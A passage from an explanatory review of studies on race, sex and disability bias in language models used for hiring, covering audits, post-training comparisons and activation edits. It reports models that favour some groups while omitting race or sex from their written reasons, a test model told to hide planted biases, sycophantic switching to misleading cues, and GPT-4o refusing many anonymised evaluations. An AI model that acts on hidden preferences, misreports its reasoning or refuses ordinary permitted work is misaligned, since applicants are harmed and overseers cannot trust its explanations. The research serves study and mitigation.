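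The direction of the bias is therefore stable, though its size varies. This counts against the simplest surface account. If each detail of a prompt shifted decisions at random, some combination of model and company should have favoured White men, and none did. But developers train on much the same text and use similar methods, so the models may simply have learned the same pattern.

The bias's unstable size makes it harder to explain as a value. If a preference is worth 2 points under one prompt and 11 under another, its size under a third is hard to predict. An employer who knew the direction of the bias could predict who would benefit, but not whether the benefit would be negligible or would decide one application in nine.

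Size and consistency can come apart almost completely, as Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, found. They asked nine models for advice on pay and prices in the Indian technology industry and changed one fact about a person's identity at a time, such as caste, religion or home region. For two answers S_a and S_b to otherwise identical prompts, they define the gap as

gap = |S_a − S_b| / ((S_a + S_b) / 2) × 100

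so salaries of 900,000 and 1,100,000 rupees differ by 20 percent. They also measured whether the same identities kept coming out ahead, using Kendall's W, which is 1 when every ranking is identical and 0 when the rankings show no agreement. Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, had the largest average gap, 37.9 percent, but a W of only about 0.12. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average gap of 12 percent and a W of 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

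Sarvam's large gaps seem to reflect mostly instability. Opus's smaller, steadier gaps are more likely to reflect a preference, although 0.34 is still far from a fixed ranking. The bias that Karvonen and Marks found is more consistent in direction than either, but they compared only two races and two sexes, and the order of two groups is much more likely to stay the same than the order of thirty regions.

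### Imitating a company's recruiter

Readers of the paper have suggested that the model imitates what it predicts a screening tool at such a company would do. On this view, a bare prompt names no company, so the model falls back on the Assistant character's usual even-handedness. When the prompt names Meta, the model draws on what it learned in pretraining about hiring at large technology companies, and may predict that their recruiters favour Black and female applicants. The gap would then come from the role rather than the model, much as in the character account. This explanation would also fit the differences An and colleagues found between American states.

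Researchers could test this by naming companies with the opposite reputation, whose recruiters are thought to prefer men or members of the ethnic majority. Technology companies in China, Russia or India might be suitable. The gap should shrink or reverse if the model is imitating the recruiters, but persist if it reflects the model's own preference. Researchers would first have to ask the model to predict whom each company's recruiters would prefer, because the gap might also persist if the model doesn't associate the company with that reputation.

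Karvonen and Marks did not run this test, but some of their results bear on it. They suspected that Meta's language about diversity, combined with the anti-bias instructions, was producing the gap. When they deleted the last part of the culture text, which included a line about needing many different voices on every team, the gap stayed about the same size. So the models were not simply following the diversity passages. They could still have been acting on the company's reputation, because the prompt still named Meta, or on a few slogans that remained earlier in the text, such as "Serve everyone" and "Give people a voice".

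The gap was in the same direction for a job in Texas at Palantir, a software company best known for its military and intelligence work. Many people would expect Palantir's recruiters to have a different outlook from Meta's, but Karvonen and Marks did not check whether the models expect this too.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, came closer to the proposed test by moving the vacancy to Japan, where women hold about 11 percent of managerial positions. They converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and put each one under twelve male and twelve female names. They asked five models, in Japanese, to score the candidates from 1 to 10 for a job at a Japanese company. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average, and they had the advantage for finance manager and doctor as well as for secretary and nurse. They also scored 0.14 points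 higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, where a model imitating a typical Japanese recruiter would be unlikely to favour them.

However, the companies were fictional, so the models had no reputation to imitate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the Japanese versions of the résumés, which still described American careers. The study covered only sex, so it doesn't show whether the racial gap would persist under the same change.

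A weaker version of the imitation explanation, compatible with the Japanese result, is that the models may play much the same recruiter everywhere, one with the outlook of an American personnel department. But a role that stays the same in every setting doesn't imitate any particular company, and this version is close to the character account of the Assistant. It also needs a reason why such a recruiter is almost perfectly even-handed when the prompt is bare.

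Imitation also doesn't easily explain the effect of the top-10-percent rule, since the rule gives no information about a company's attitudes. A strict rule doesn't automatically leave more room for a gap either, because p(1 − p), where p is the acceptance rate, is the same at 10 percent as at 90. A demanding standard may turn many clear acceptances into close calls, which a small bias can then decide. That would resemble Rozado's results, where models showed a clear preference for women only when they had to choose between two similar CVs. This is a guess, and the effect of selectivity remains unexplained.

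### Instructions to be fair

Telling a model not to discriminate is the easiest remedy, and it works well in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks's four instructions ranged from a brief legal reminder to a three-paragraph statement on fairness. The long statement warned that a language model might, with good intentions, consistently favour one group. Another instruction ruled out discrimination either in favour of or against historically disadvantaged groups. Neither of these two instructions, read literally, is consistent with an employer wanting the model to favour Black applicants.

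The instruction to check for hidden assumptions could have increased bias. It asked the model to consider whether a requirement that a candidate didn't meet was an arbitrary filter that might exclude protected groups, which could encourage leniency towards some candidates. The main results average over all four instructions, so they show that such instructions are unreliable in general, but not whether the clearest ones fail as badly as the rest.

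Hoffstedde and colleagues tried a blunter instruction, telling the model to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The women's advantage fell from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Removing the names from the prompt eliminated the advantage, because the male and female versions were then identical. But GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42 percent of the applications when a placeholder replaced the name.

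Results from other settings are mixed. Keita and colleagues cite two studies of fairness instructions. Glazko and colleagues (2024) reduced bias against disabled people with them, but Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that they only hid a bias at the surface. Nair and colleagues added one sentence to their salary prompts asking for a fair and unbiased response. The average gap fell for most of the nine models, with the largest drop in Sarvam 105B, from 46.8 to 34.9 percent in English. The gap grew for GLM 5.1 in both English and Hinglish. For DeepSeek V3.2, it grew very slightly in English and shrank in Hinglish.

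Some of these improvements may reflect more consistent answers rather than less bias. The gap that Nair and colleagues measure counts any difference between two answers, whichever identity comes out ahead, so an instruction that only makes a model's answers more consistent will reduce it. Sarvam, which improved most, is also one of the two models with the least consistent rankings.

A model that stays biased after being told not to be may be unable to comply, rather than acting on a strong preference. Similarly, jurors often fail to disregard something they were told to ignore, even when they have no wish to disobey. To discount a name, a model would have to detect how much the name had influenced its judgement, and an instruction doesn't give it that ability. The reasons models write for their decisions are some evidence of whether they have it.

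### The reasons that models give

Where the decisions were biased, Karvonen and Marks checked the written reasoning for mentions of race or sex. They searched for keywords and had GPT-4o review the texts, and found none. They then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which is trained to reason before it answers, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the name changed its decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex in any of those cases.

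One of the 63 résumés belonged to a military network specialist with an engineering degree and about twenty years of experience. The applicant got an interview under the name Tamika Williams but not under the name Todd Baker. Claude wrote that Williams's experience was mostly in government but that the core skills were transferable. When it rejected Baker, it wrote that the same government background and unpolished résumé "might not put him in the top tier". Claude listed nearly the same strengths and weaknesses both times but weighed them differently, and either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who had not read the other.

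Some of the 63 changes probably reflect ordinary instability, since almost any small edit to a prompt will change a few close decisions. In those cases there was no bias to disclose in the reasoning. The overall gap shows that instability can't explain all of the changes.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that models leave out of their reasoning, so that nobody has to guess in advance what to look for. Their program shows a language model 30 sample applications and asks which features might sway a decision. For each feature, it rewrites many applications in two versions, one with the feature and one without, and submits both to the model under test. The feature counts as an unmentioned bias if it meets two conditions:

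- The decisions that change go in one direction more often than chance would explain, by McNemar's test with a correction for the number of features.
- The model cites the feature as a factor in no more than 30 percent of the cases where its decision changed. Dismissing the feature as irrelevant counts as citing it.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the program by telling Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants, and either to say so or to keep it secret. The program detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

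They then tested seven models on three tasks: screening résumés, approving loans and admitting students to a university. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants whose names or affiliations suggested that they were Black, mostly by 3 to 5 points, without giving sex or race as a reason. These gaps are smaller than the ones Karvonen and Marks found, perhaps because all the models reasoned before they answered. Across the three tasks, every effect of sex that the models didn't mention favoured women, and every such effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group.

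The program also found biases that earlier researchers had not looked for. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description mentioned no language. Two Gemma models approved loans more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, when the application had a formal tone. Those two models and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English. Unlike the biases about sex and race, these did not appear consistently across tasks.

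A program that writes its own test cases will produce some odd ones, such as a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model remove features whose two versions differed in more than the feature itself. This eliminated 42 percent of the features, but some confounded comparisons probably remain. For example, a more formal application may also look more careful.

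Grok 4.1 Fast left far fewer biases unmentioned than the other models. Thirty features counted as unmentioned biases in at least one of the other six models, but only three of those counted in Grok. This was only partly because Grok disclosed more. It cited ten of the remaining 27 features too often for them to count, but the other 17 had no significant effect on its decisions.

When Grok openly mentioned demographics, its remarks depended on the task. In university admissions, it described one applicant as "likely underrepresented minority based on name" and counted this in her favour as diversity. It cited race in 67.5 percent of ordinary admissions cases. GPT-4.1, which favoured minority applicants by 2.6 points, cited race in 6 percent. On loan applications, Grok sometimes noted demographic details and called them irrelevant. Many American admissions officers have treated diversity as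 a legitimate consideration, but loan officers are not supposed to, so these remarks are consistent with Grok imitating how people in each role are expected to behave.

Grok's admissions remarks also come closest, in these studies, to a model treating race as a reason. But the program stops testing a feature once a model cites it routinely, so Arcuschin and colleagues did not measure whether race changed Grok's admissions decisions. They think the underlying bias exists in Grok too.

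### Concealment or lack of access

The other models may be leaving race out of their explanations to conceal a preference. Developers discourage answers that openly judge people by race, and a model trained this way might learn not to mention race while still acting on it. The planted biases in Gemma show that a model can do this on command. The omission is also selective. When the program moved a job applicant's address to the city where the job was, acceptance rose by 20 points in one test, and the model's explanations discussed location in every case where its decision changed.

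Alternatively, the model may not have had access to the process behind its decision when it wrote its reasoning. A model does a lot of computation between reading a name and writing each word, and its chain of thought contains only what it writes. The name might slightly improve its impression of the whole application, and the model might then write a justification to match. A model often has to write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation to get the answer, but it can judge a résumé without writing anything, so the name's influence doesn't have to appear in the text.

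Developers have little reason to train a model to hide the bias towards formal writing, but the Gemma models still left it out of their reasoning. A model can therefore leave out an influence without having learned to conceal it. Whether a model mentions a bias may depend more on the size of the effect. A 20-point effect of location is hard to miss, while an effect of 3 or 4 points decides only a few close cases, each of which has other plausible explanations.

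Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to make it much better at reporting what affected its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model made from the same base model. On loan applications, both cited about 97 percent of the features that affected their decisions, and both left three unmentioned. But in another kind of test, where researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a Stanford professor's opinion about the answer, Chua and Evans had found that reasoning models acknowledged the hint's influence 59 percent of the time and ordinary models 7 percent. The influence of a name may be harder to report because it may be spread across the model's judgement of the whole application, whereas a planted hint is a separate item in the prompt that the model can point to.

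This evidence makes it plausible that the model's reasoning lacks access to what influenced the decision, but it doesn't rule out that the model is concealing the influence of race and sex, and both could be true. A preference that the model acts on and conceals would be a reason for its decision, and so a value in the most demanding sense, while an influence that its reasoning never had access to would be only a cause. Karvonen and Marks removed most of the gap by editing the activations that mark race and sex. This confirms that the information affected the decision, but not that the model could have reported it.

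## Comparing models before and after post-training

The audits described so far tested finished assistants, so they can't show when in training a bias arose. Some developers of open models also release the base model each assistant was trained from, which lets researchers give both models the same applications.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared 20 instruction-tuned models with nine base models on 177 occupations, which together cover nearly half of American employment. For each occupation they generated 100 candidates, drawing education, work experience and skills mostly from government data about the job. They made eight versions of every candidate, one for each combination of sex, race (Black or White) and whether the person reported a disability.

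The design differs from a paired-résumé audit in two ways. A block of personal details stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status, so the model didn't have to infer them from a name. The two candidates in each pair also had different qualifications. The model read the job requirements and both résumés, then answered "1" or "2". Each model made 70,800 of these choices.

Since everything varies at once, Wang and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects. For candidates i and j, they fitted

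ln [P(select i) / P(select j)] = Σ β_d · (d_i − d_j) + δ · (X_i − X_j) + order

where d is 1 if the candidate belongs to a group and 0 otherwise, X stands for the qualifications, and the last term allows for which résumé came first. The coefficient β_d is the log discrimination ratio, the natural logarithm of how often the model selects a member of the group relative to an equally qualified person outside it. Zero means equal treatment.

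The instruction-tuned models had a log discrimination ratio of +0.119 for women. Since e^0.119 is about 1.13, they selected women about 13 percent more often than equally qualified men, or 53 times out of 100 when one of each applied. The ratio was +0.079 for Black candidates (8 percent more selections than White candidates) and −0.066 for people reporting a disability (6 percent fewer).

Wang and colleagues compare the models with human employers using a meta-analysis of 169 experiments with fictitious applications in several countries. In those experiments, women had 4 percent more success than men, Black applicants 32 percent less than White ones, and disabled applicants 41 percent less than others. The models reverse the racial gap and show a much smaller disability penalty. The Kline experiment on large American companies found a smaller racial gap, with a log ratio of about −0.09, which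 is roughly the size of the models' preference for Black candidates.

The advantages for women and for Black candidates are also roughly additive. Wang and colleagues found no significant interaction between sex and race, so Black men were favored over White men as well. An and colleagues found a different pattern in GPT-3.5, where a Black name helped women and hurt men.

### Did post-training amplify the bias?

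Ten of the instruction-tuned models had a matching base model. All ten belong to the Llama, Qwen or Olmo families, because OpenAI and Google don't release the base models behind GPT-5 and Gemini. In these pairs, post-training raised the advantage for women by 396 percent, to about five times its original size, and the advantage for Black candidates by 413 percent. It also worsened the disability penalty by 152 percent.

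The percentages are large partly because the starting values are tiny, which also makes the percentages unstable. In the first version of the paper, which covered 27 models, Wang and colleagues gave the three figures as 325, 330 and 171 percent.

A bigger problem is that the base models barely responded to anything about the candidates, including their qualifications. The regression explained essentially none of the variation in their choices. An extra year of work experience raised a candidate's chance of selection only from 50 to 52 percent. Post-training made the models respond more to the candidates' details, so the weights on qualifications rose too, by 235 to 352 percent. The weights from the ten matched pairs before and after post-training are below.

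| Candidate's characteristic | Base | After post-training | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.0255 | +0.1263 | 5.0 |
| Black | +0.0187 | +0.0960 | 5.1 |
| Reports a disability | −0.0345 | −0.0871 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | +0.0214 | +0.0967 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | +0.0938 | +0.3994 | 4.3 |
| Higher general skills (1 standard deviation) | +0.0741 | +0.3041 | 4.1 |
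| Higher grades (1 standard deviation) | +0.1422 | +0.4964 | 3.5 |
| In-demand technology skills | +0.0881 | +0.2953 | 3.4 |

In this kind of regression, a model that chooses less randomly gets larger coefficients on everything. If post-training had only reduced randomness, every coefficient would have grown by the same factor. The coefficients on qualifications grew about fourfold on average, and dividing the demographic coefficients by that growth leaves much smaller changes. Depending on which qualification is used for comparison, the relative weight on being a woman rose by 10 to 48 percent, and the relative weight on being Black rose by 14 to 53 percent. The relative weight on disability fell by 25 to 44 percent.

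Before post-training, being a woman helped a candidate as much as 3.3 extra months of work experience, and afterward it helped as much as 3.8 months. The benefit of being Black rose from 2.4 months to 2.9. Having a disability hurt a candidate as much as having 4.4 fewer months of experience before post-training, and 2.6 fewer after it. By this measure all three groups gained, and disabled candidates gained the most, which is nearly the opposite of what the headline percentages suggest.

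The relative gains for women and Black candidates may not be real. The standard errors of the two base estimates are 17 and 24 percent of the estimates themselves, so chance could easily produce increases this small. The relative fall in the disability penalty is harder to attribute to chance.

For an applicant, "amplifies" is the right word, because the gap in selection rates between equally qualified women and men grew from about 1 percentage point to 6. A model that picks almost at random treats the sexes equally, but no employer would use it. The relative weights are better evidence about values, because they measure how much group membership counts relative to merit. Post-training seems to have changed them only modestly.

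Post-training also added a lean towards women that hardly depends on the job, much like the one Rozado found across 70 professions. Wang and colleagues estimated how the advantage for women varied with the share of women in an occupation. For the base models, it was almost exactly zero in the most male-dominated occupation and about 0.05 in the most female-dominated one, which looks like a stereotype about who does which job. After post-training, the advantage was about 0.11 in the most male-dominated occupation and about 0.15 in the most female-dominated one. Multiplying the base models' advantage by four would have left the first figure near zero. The corresponding estimates for race are too imprecise to show whether the same thing happened.

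### More responsive to every cue

Post-training has a similar effect on how models respond to cues unrelated to demographics. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave multiple-choice questions to five pairs of small base and instruction-tuned models. They added misleading cues, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably C, and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the cue switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested. Llama's instruction-tuned version switched about 5,950 times and its base model 11 times. In three other families, the base model switched between 1 and 4 percent as often as the instruction-tuned version.

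Gupta and colleagues then ran the base models on the same prompts and examined their activations to check whether the models encoded the cues without acting on them. They found only a weak trace of the cues, so they conclude that post-training largely created the susceptibility.

One could object that post-training simply makes models more sensitive to instructions. Gupta and colleagues reply that only one of their seven cues resembles an instruction. The others include irrelevant facts and worked examples with wrong answers. This is a fair answer to that objection, but not to the broader one that post-training makes a model respond more to everything in the prompt. A base model that answered A to every question would never switch, so it would look immune to misleading cues when it was actually ignoring the whole prompt. The hiring data address this objection better because they include the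 weights on qualifications, which show how much a model's responsiveness grew in general.

The fifth family, Qwen2.5, was an exception. The cues swayed its base model even more often than they swayed its assistant. Gupta and colleagues note that its developer, Alibaba, used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it, though they can't tell whether this caused the difference.

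This possibility affects how to read the hiring results, because two of the nine base models Wang and colleagues tested are from the same family. The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, so the lean did not begin with post-training. But pretraining and post-training are not fully separate in recent models, because a base model that has learned from text written by assistants may have picked up some of their habits before its own post-training.

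### Whose qualifications count for more

Wang and colleagues also found that the models gave different amounts of credit for the same qualifications. For one additional standard deviation of skill, the instruction-tuned models gave a White man without a disability 0.19 and an otherwise similar woman 0.32. They also gave Black and disabled candidates extra credit for skill. The base models showed the same pattern at a much smaller scale.

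Under statistical discrimination, group differences should grow when the résumé contains less information. For candidates with no work experience, whose résumés also left out their general skills, the disability penalty grew from 0.07 to 0.12, as one would expect if the models assumed that disabled people are less able on average. But the advantage for women shrank from 0.14 to 0.10. It should have grown if the models assumed that women are generally more capable, and stayed the same if they simply preferred women. The models seem to give women more credit for their achievements than men, which fits neither explanation well.

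### A route through the training data

To explain why disabled candidates fare worse than the other two groups, Wang and colleagues turned to Olmo 3, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its post-training data. The set they used contains about 2.15 million example conversations, of which 110,295 teach safe behaviour. They had a language model sort the safety conversations by three increasingly strict standards:

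- The conversation mentions a person's sex, race or disability at all.
- It concerns how people in the group are, or should be, treated or judged.
- It argues that the group deserves equal standing.

Human annotators agreed with the sorting about 98 to 99 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues found that disability was under-represented compared with sex and race. They infer that the model had many examples teaching it to stand up for women and Black people but few about disabled people.

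They also looked for the difference in the models' activations. They started with a pair of White men without disabilities, changed one label on the first candidate, and measured how far this moved the model towards choosing him or her. At each layer ℓ, meaning each successive stage of the model's computation, they calculated

effect_ℓ = average of (h_ℓ,changed − h_ℓ,original) · (u_1 − u_2)

where h_ℓ is the list of activations at the end of the prompt, and u_1 and u_2 are the directions that make the model answer "1" or "2". A positive effect means that the label helps the candidate. Comparing each instruction-tuned model with its base model, they found that post-training shifted the effect of a disability label in a more negative direction than the labels for sex or race.

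In the last layer, the measured quantity is nearly the same as the model's lean towards one answer, so a negative shift there mostly repeats the result from the hiring decisions and adds little independent confirmation. Measurements in the earlier layers can show where in the computation the shift begins, but they don't connect it to any conversation in the training set.

The link between the data and the bias is therefore a correlation across three groups, based on one model family's data. Disability also differs from race and sex in many other ways. For example, it can affect whether someone is able to do a particular job, and a résumé that doesn't specify the disability leaves the model to guess whether it does. Wang and colleagues did not retrain Olmo with more conversations about disability to see whether the penalty shrank, though the open data make this possible. If the relative weights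 are the better measure, disabled candidates started furthest behind and gained the most ground, so the remaining penalty may come more from pretraining than from any neglect afterwards.

### Why the bias has this direction

The most detailed explanations for why models favour women and Black applicants come from an online discussion of the Karvonen and Marks study. They are conjectures that nobody in the discussion tested.

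Some readers think, much as Gao and colleagues do, that developers used crude methods and overcorrected for an expected bias towards White men. This would explain why race and sex, which get the most public attention, show the largest advantages. It could also explain why a cue that developers overlooked, such as dialect, can still count against a speaker after post-training. But the base models that Wang and colleagues tested slightly disfavoured White men. Developers may still have trained against a bias that they expected and didn't check for, or the base models may have biases that show up in stories but not in a choice between "1" and "2".

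Another reader argued that companies had little selfish reason to fix the bias. A company whose model appeared to discriminate against Black applicants would face a scandal, so it might welcome some bias in the other direction as a margin of safety, especially if the model never mentioned that bias. The reader didn't think this had actually happened. Others replied that discrimination in either direction is illegal for many of the employers who buy these systems, so at least the customers have a reason to want it fixed.

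One of the study's two authors offered a third explanation, that models pick up the bias along with other traits. Educated people who write online tend to be left-leaning, so a model trained to write like an educated person may inherit their politics. Training a model to sound harmless might have the same effect if harmless-sounding text is more common among left-leaning writers. The author guessed that most of developers' deliberate political adjustments push models to the right, but warned readers not to treat this as strong evidence about any company's practice. A critic replied that the models are further left than educated writers in general and harder to argue out of their views, and took this as a sign that developers had trained for it.

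The third explanation applies the character account to politics. If it is right, a model could develop the gap without being trained on race or hiring, and removing the gap might require changing the assistant's whole manner. The disability penalty seems to count against this explanation, since educated left-leaning people would presumably say that employers should treat disabled applicants fairly. But the objection is weaker when measured by relative weights, which show that post-training helped all three groups.

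Because Olmo's data is open, researchers could test directly what causes the lean. They could delete every conversation about how to treat women, Black people or disabled people, repeat the post-training on the rest, and give the new model the same hiring choices. Most of the lean should disappear if developers' corrections caused it, but most should remain if it is a side effect of training the model to adopt an educated and harmless manner.

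### Stereotypes formed during a task

All of these explanations assume that the bias is in the model before it evaluates any applicants. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that a model can also form a bias while making hiring decisions. They adapted a game that psychologists at Princeton and Chicago had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the player fills one job by choosing among four applicants, one from each village. The player then learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if it did. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success at every job, but the player doesn't know this.

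The theory behind the game comes from Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*. They argue that false stereotypes can arise without any prejudice, when someone who only wants good results tries too few alternatives. Suppose a player hires a Tufa doctor and it works out. Hiring another Tufa for the next medical job is sensible and will probably work out too, so the player never learns that an Aima doctor would have done just as well. *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, the experiment with human players, notes that even an optimal decision-maker can form false impressions this way.

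The success rate makes the trap easy to fall into. The jobs are divided into four classes based on how much warmth and competence people associate with them, so each class has about ten vacancies in a game. A player who stays with one village until a hire fails will see, on average, one failure in those ten rounds. The player couldn't spot a mistake from the score either, because every strategy earns 90 percent on average.

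Wu and colleagues measured how unevenly the villages ended up spread over the job classes with a stratification index,

SI = 2 − average of H(p_g), where H(p_g) = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p_g lists the shares of village g's hires that went to each of the four job classes. If a village's hires are spread equally over the classes, H is 2 and the village adds nothing to the index. If they all go to one class, H is 0 and the village scores the maximum of 2. Random hiring gives 0.25 rather than 0, because about ten hires per village are too few to spread out evenly by chance. Human players averaged 0.84 and the leading models 1.39. OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83, which is close to complete segregation.

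Newer and larger models segregated more than older and smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise conclusions from earlier results and act on them. A weak model that doesn't use earlier results spreads the jobs around more or less by accident, much as a base model treats candidates evenly because it doesn't use their résumés.

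Invented names could still carry associations from the training text. To check, Wu and colleagues asked five of the models to fill a single vacancy with no history, repeated this 400 times for each model and prompt, and calculated the index for the pooled choices. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, and because all were below 0.25, they concluded that the models had no associations at the start. That threshold is too generous, because chance unevenness shrinks as choices accumulate. With 400 choices divided equally among the villages, random hiring would score only about 0.02. The models scored close to that, between 0.03 and 0.08, when they reasoned first. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 when it answered directly, and its pattern of hiring was also the most similar from one game to the next, so some of its segregation probably reflects associations it already had. For most of the others,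 the village that got the good jobs changed from game to game, as it should if the bias came from early luck.

Telling the models to be fair, or describing the city as one that values diversity, sometimes helped but was unreliable. Asking for reasoning or making the answers more random made little difference. Wu and colleagues had more success when they rewarded variety with a bonus of 1/(1 + n) points for each hire, where n is the number of people from the same village already hired in that class of jobs. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini spread the jobs more evenly than random hiring would.

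The models gave up the stereotype as soon as it lowered their scores, so it seems to be a by-product of pursuing a high score rather than a value in itself. Within a single game, though, the stereotype would pass several tests for a value. The model favours the same village for the same work round after round, an observer could predict its next choice, and the model could openly give the reason that earlier hires from that village did well. But it may favour a different village in the next game, so consistency within one conversation is weak evidence of a lasting preference.

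This mechanism can't explain the results of the résumé audits, where each decision stands alone and the model gets no feedback. It could also favor any group, whereas audits of newer models repeatedly find an advantage for women. It is a separate source of bias that the usual tests would miss. Wu and colleagues point out that newer models do better on standard bias tests that ask one question at a time, but worse in the game. A hiring agent that remembers how its earlier recruits turned out could pass an audit on its first day and develop a stereotype about a real group months later.

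## Measuring and editing demographic information inside models

An audit covers only a model's decisions. When a developer has released a model's weights, researchers can also measure and change the computation the model performs between reading a name and giving an answer. Karvonen and Marks removed most of the hiring gap by changing this computation.

### Concepts as directions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, has 18 layers and 2,048 numbers in each list. Each list gives a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, just as two numbers give a point on a map.

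Changing an applicant's name from a Black one to a White one shifts the model's activations. The shift varies a little with the résumé and the pair of names, but the shifts share a common part, which is the direction for race. Researchers usually find this direction by running the model on many texts about each group, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting one average from the other. Schools, jobs and hobbies vary within both groups, so their effects mostly cancel out.

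Researchers then scale the difference to a length of 1, which gives a direction u. For any activation h, they can compute

score = h · u = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + h₃u₃ + …

which measures how far h lies towards one group or the other. To steer the model, they add a multiple of u to h.

The subtraction captures every systematic difference between the two sets of texts, and the researchers choose what to call the result. If the White-named people in the texts tended to live in richer suburbs, a "race" direction would partly be a direction for wealth. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports an extreme case in its title and cites earlier evidence that the prompts used to build a direction affect the result.

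### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks wanted the model to process every application as though the applicant were halfway between the groups. They applied a four-step method at every layer.

1. They ran the model on invented decision scenarios from an earlier study by Tamkin and colleagues, and averaged the activations over all tokens. This gave one average for each group, r₊ and r₋ (for example, White and Black).
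2. They subtracted r₋ from r₊, divided each number in the result by the standard deviation of that activation, and scaled the whole to a length of 1. The division keeps a few activations with very large values from dominating the direction u.
3. They computed the midpoint between the two groups' scores, b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. While the model read a real application, they moved every activation v to the midpoint for both race and sex:

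v′ = v − (v · u_race − b_race) u_race − (v · u_sex − b_sex) u_sex

This invented example uses race only, two activations instead of thousands, and standard deviations of 1. Suppose the averages are (5.5, 1.5) for White names and (1.5, 4.5) for Black names. The difference is (4, −3), which has a length of 5, so u is (0.8, −0.6). The two averages have scores of 3.5 and −1.5, so their midpoint b is 1.

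Now the model reads one résumé under two names. With the White name, the activation is (6, 3) and its score is 6 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6 = 3. This is 2 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 2u, or (1.6, −1.2), and leaves (4.4, 4.2). With the Black name, the activation is (2, 6) and its score is −2, which is 3 below the midpoint. The edit adds 3u, or (2.4, −1.8), and the result is again (4.4, 4.2). The rest of the model receives the same numbers for both names, so it can't treat them differently. In a real model, the two versions would also differ slightly in other directions, and the edit would not remove those differences.

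A simpler edit sets the score to zero instead of the midpoint. It worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because zero was far from any score they normally produce.

With the midpoint edit, the gaps in all four open models were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5 points. Karvonen and Marks also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, to check how much the edit damaged the models. The table shows exam scores and the share of candidates accepted with the realistic hiring prompt, both in percent.

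| Model | Exam, before | Exam, after | Accepted, before | Accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

Three of the four models lost little general ability, but the change in acceptance rates is more of a problem. Rates moved by at most 1.8 points with the simple prompt, but with the realistic one, Gemma-3 12B accepted 13.5 points more candidates after the edit. Correcting the bias, which Karvonen and Marks say is the main reason for such changes, can't fully explain this increase. Even if this model's race and sex gaps had both been 12 points, about the largest average gap they report, it would have accepted only about 66 percent of Black women, the most favoured group, before the edit. Afterwards it accepted 67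 percent of all candidates. The edit must have made the model more lenient in general, so an employer who used it would need to reset the hiring threshold.

The edit also worked when names did not indicate the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network, using Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, for Black candidates and Georgetown and Emory for white ones. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse alumni. The edit removed most of this advantage, although its directions came from other texts, in which names and explicit labels signalled race.

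The résumé audits left open whether models react to race or to something peculiar about the names, and this result helps answer that. A line about Morehouse and a name like Tamika have little in common except what they suggest about the person. If one edit removes the effect of both, the model probably represents that suggestion in much the same way in both cases and uses it in the decision. But the suggestion could still include things correlated with race, such as family income.

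### An edit that transferred poorly

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. Nguyen and Tan asked the models to admit students or hire workers from short invented profiles. Gemma favoured White and Asian names over Black and Latino ones, while LLaMA favoured Asian and Latino names. The larger models, by contrast, leaned towards Black candidates. Nguyen and Tan also had to search for prompt formats that produced any bias, and ended up with a different one for each model.

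Instead of subtracting averages, they trained a program to search for the part of the activations that carries race. The program takes two applicants, a source s and a target t, and replaces the target's activations H(t) with

H(t)′ = P⊥ H(t) + P H(s)

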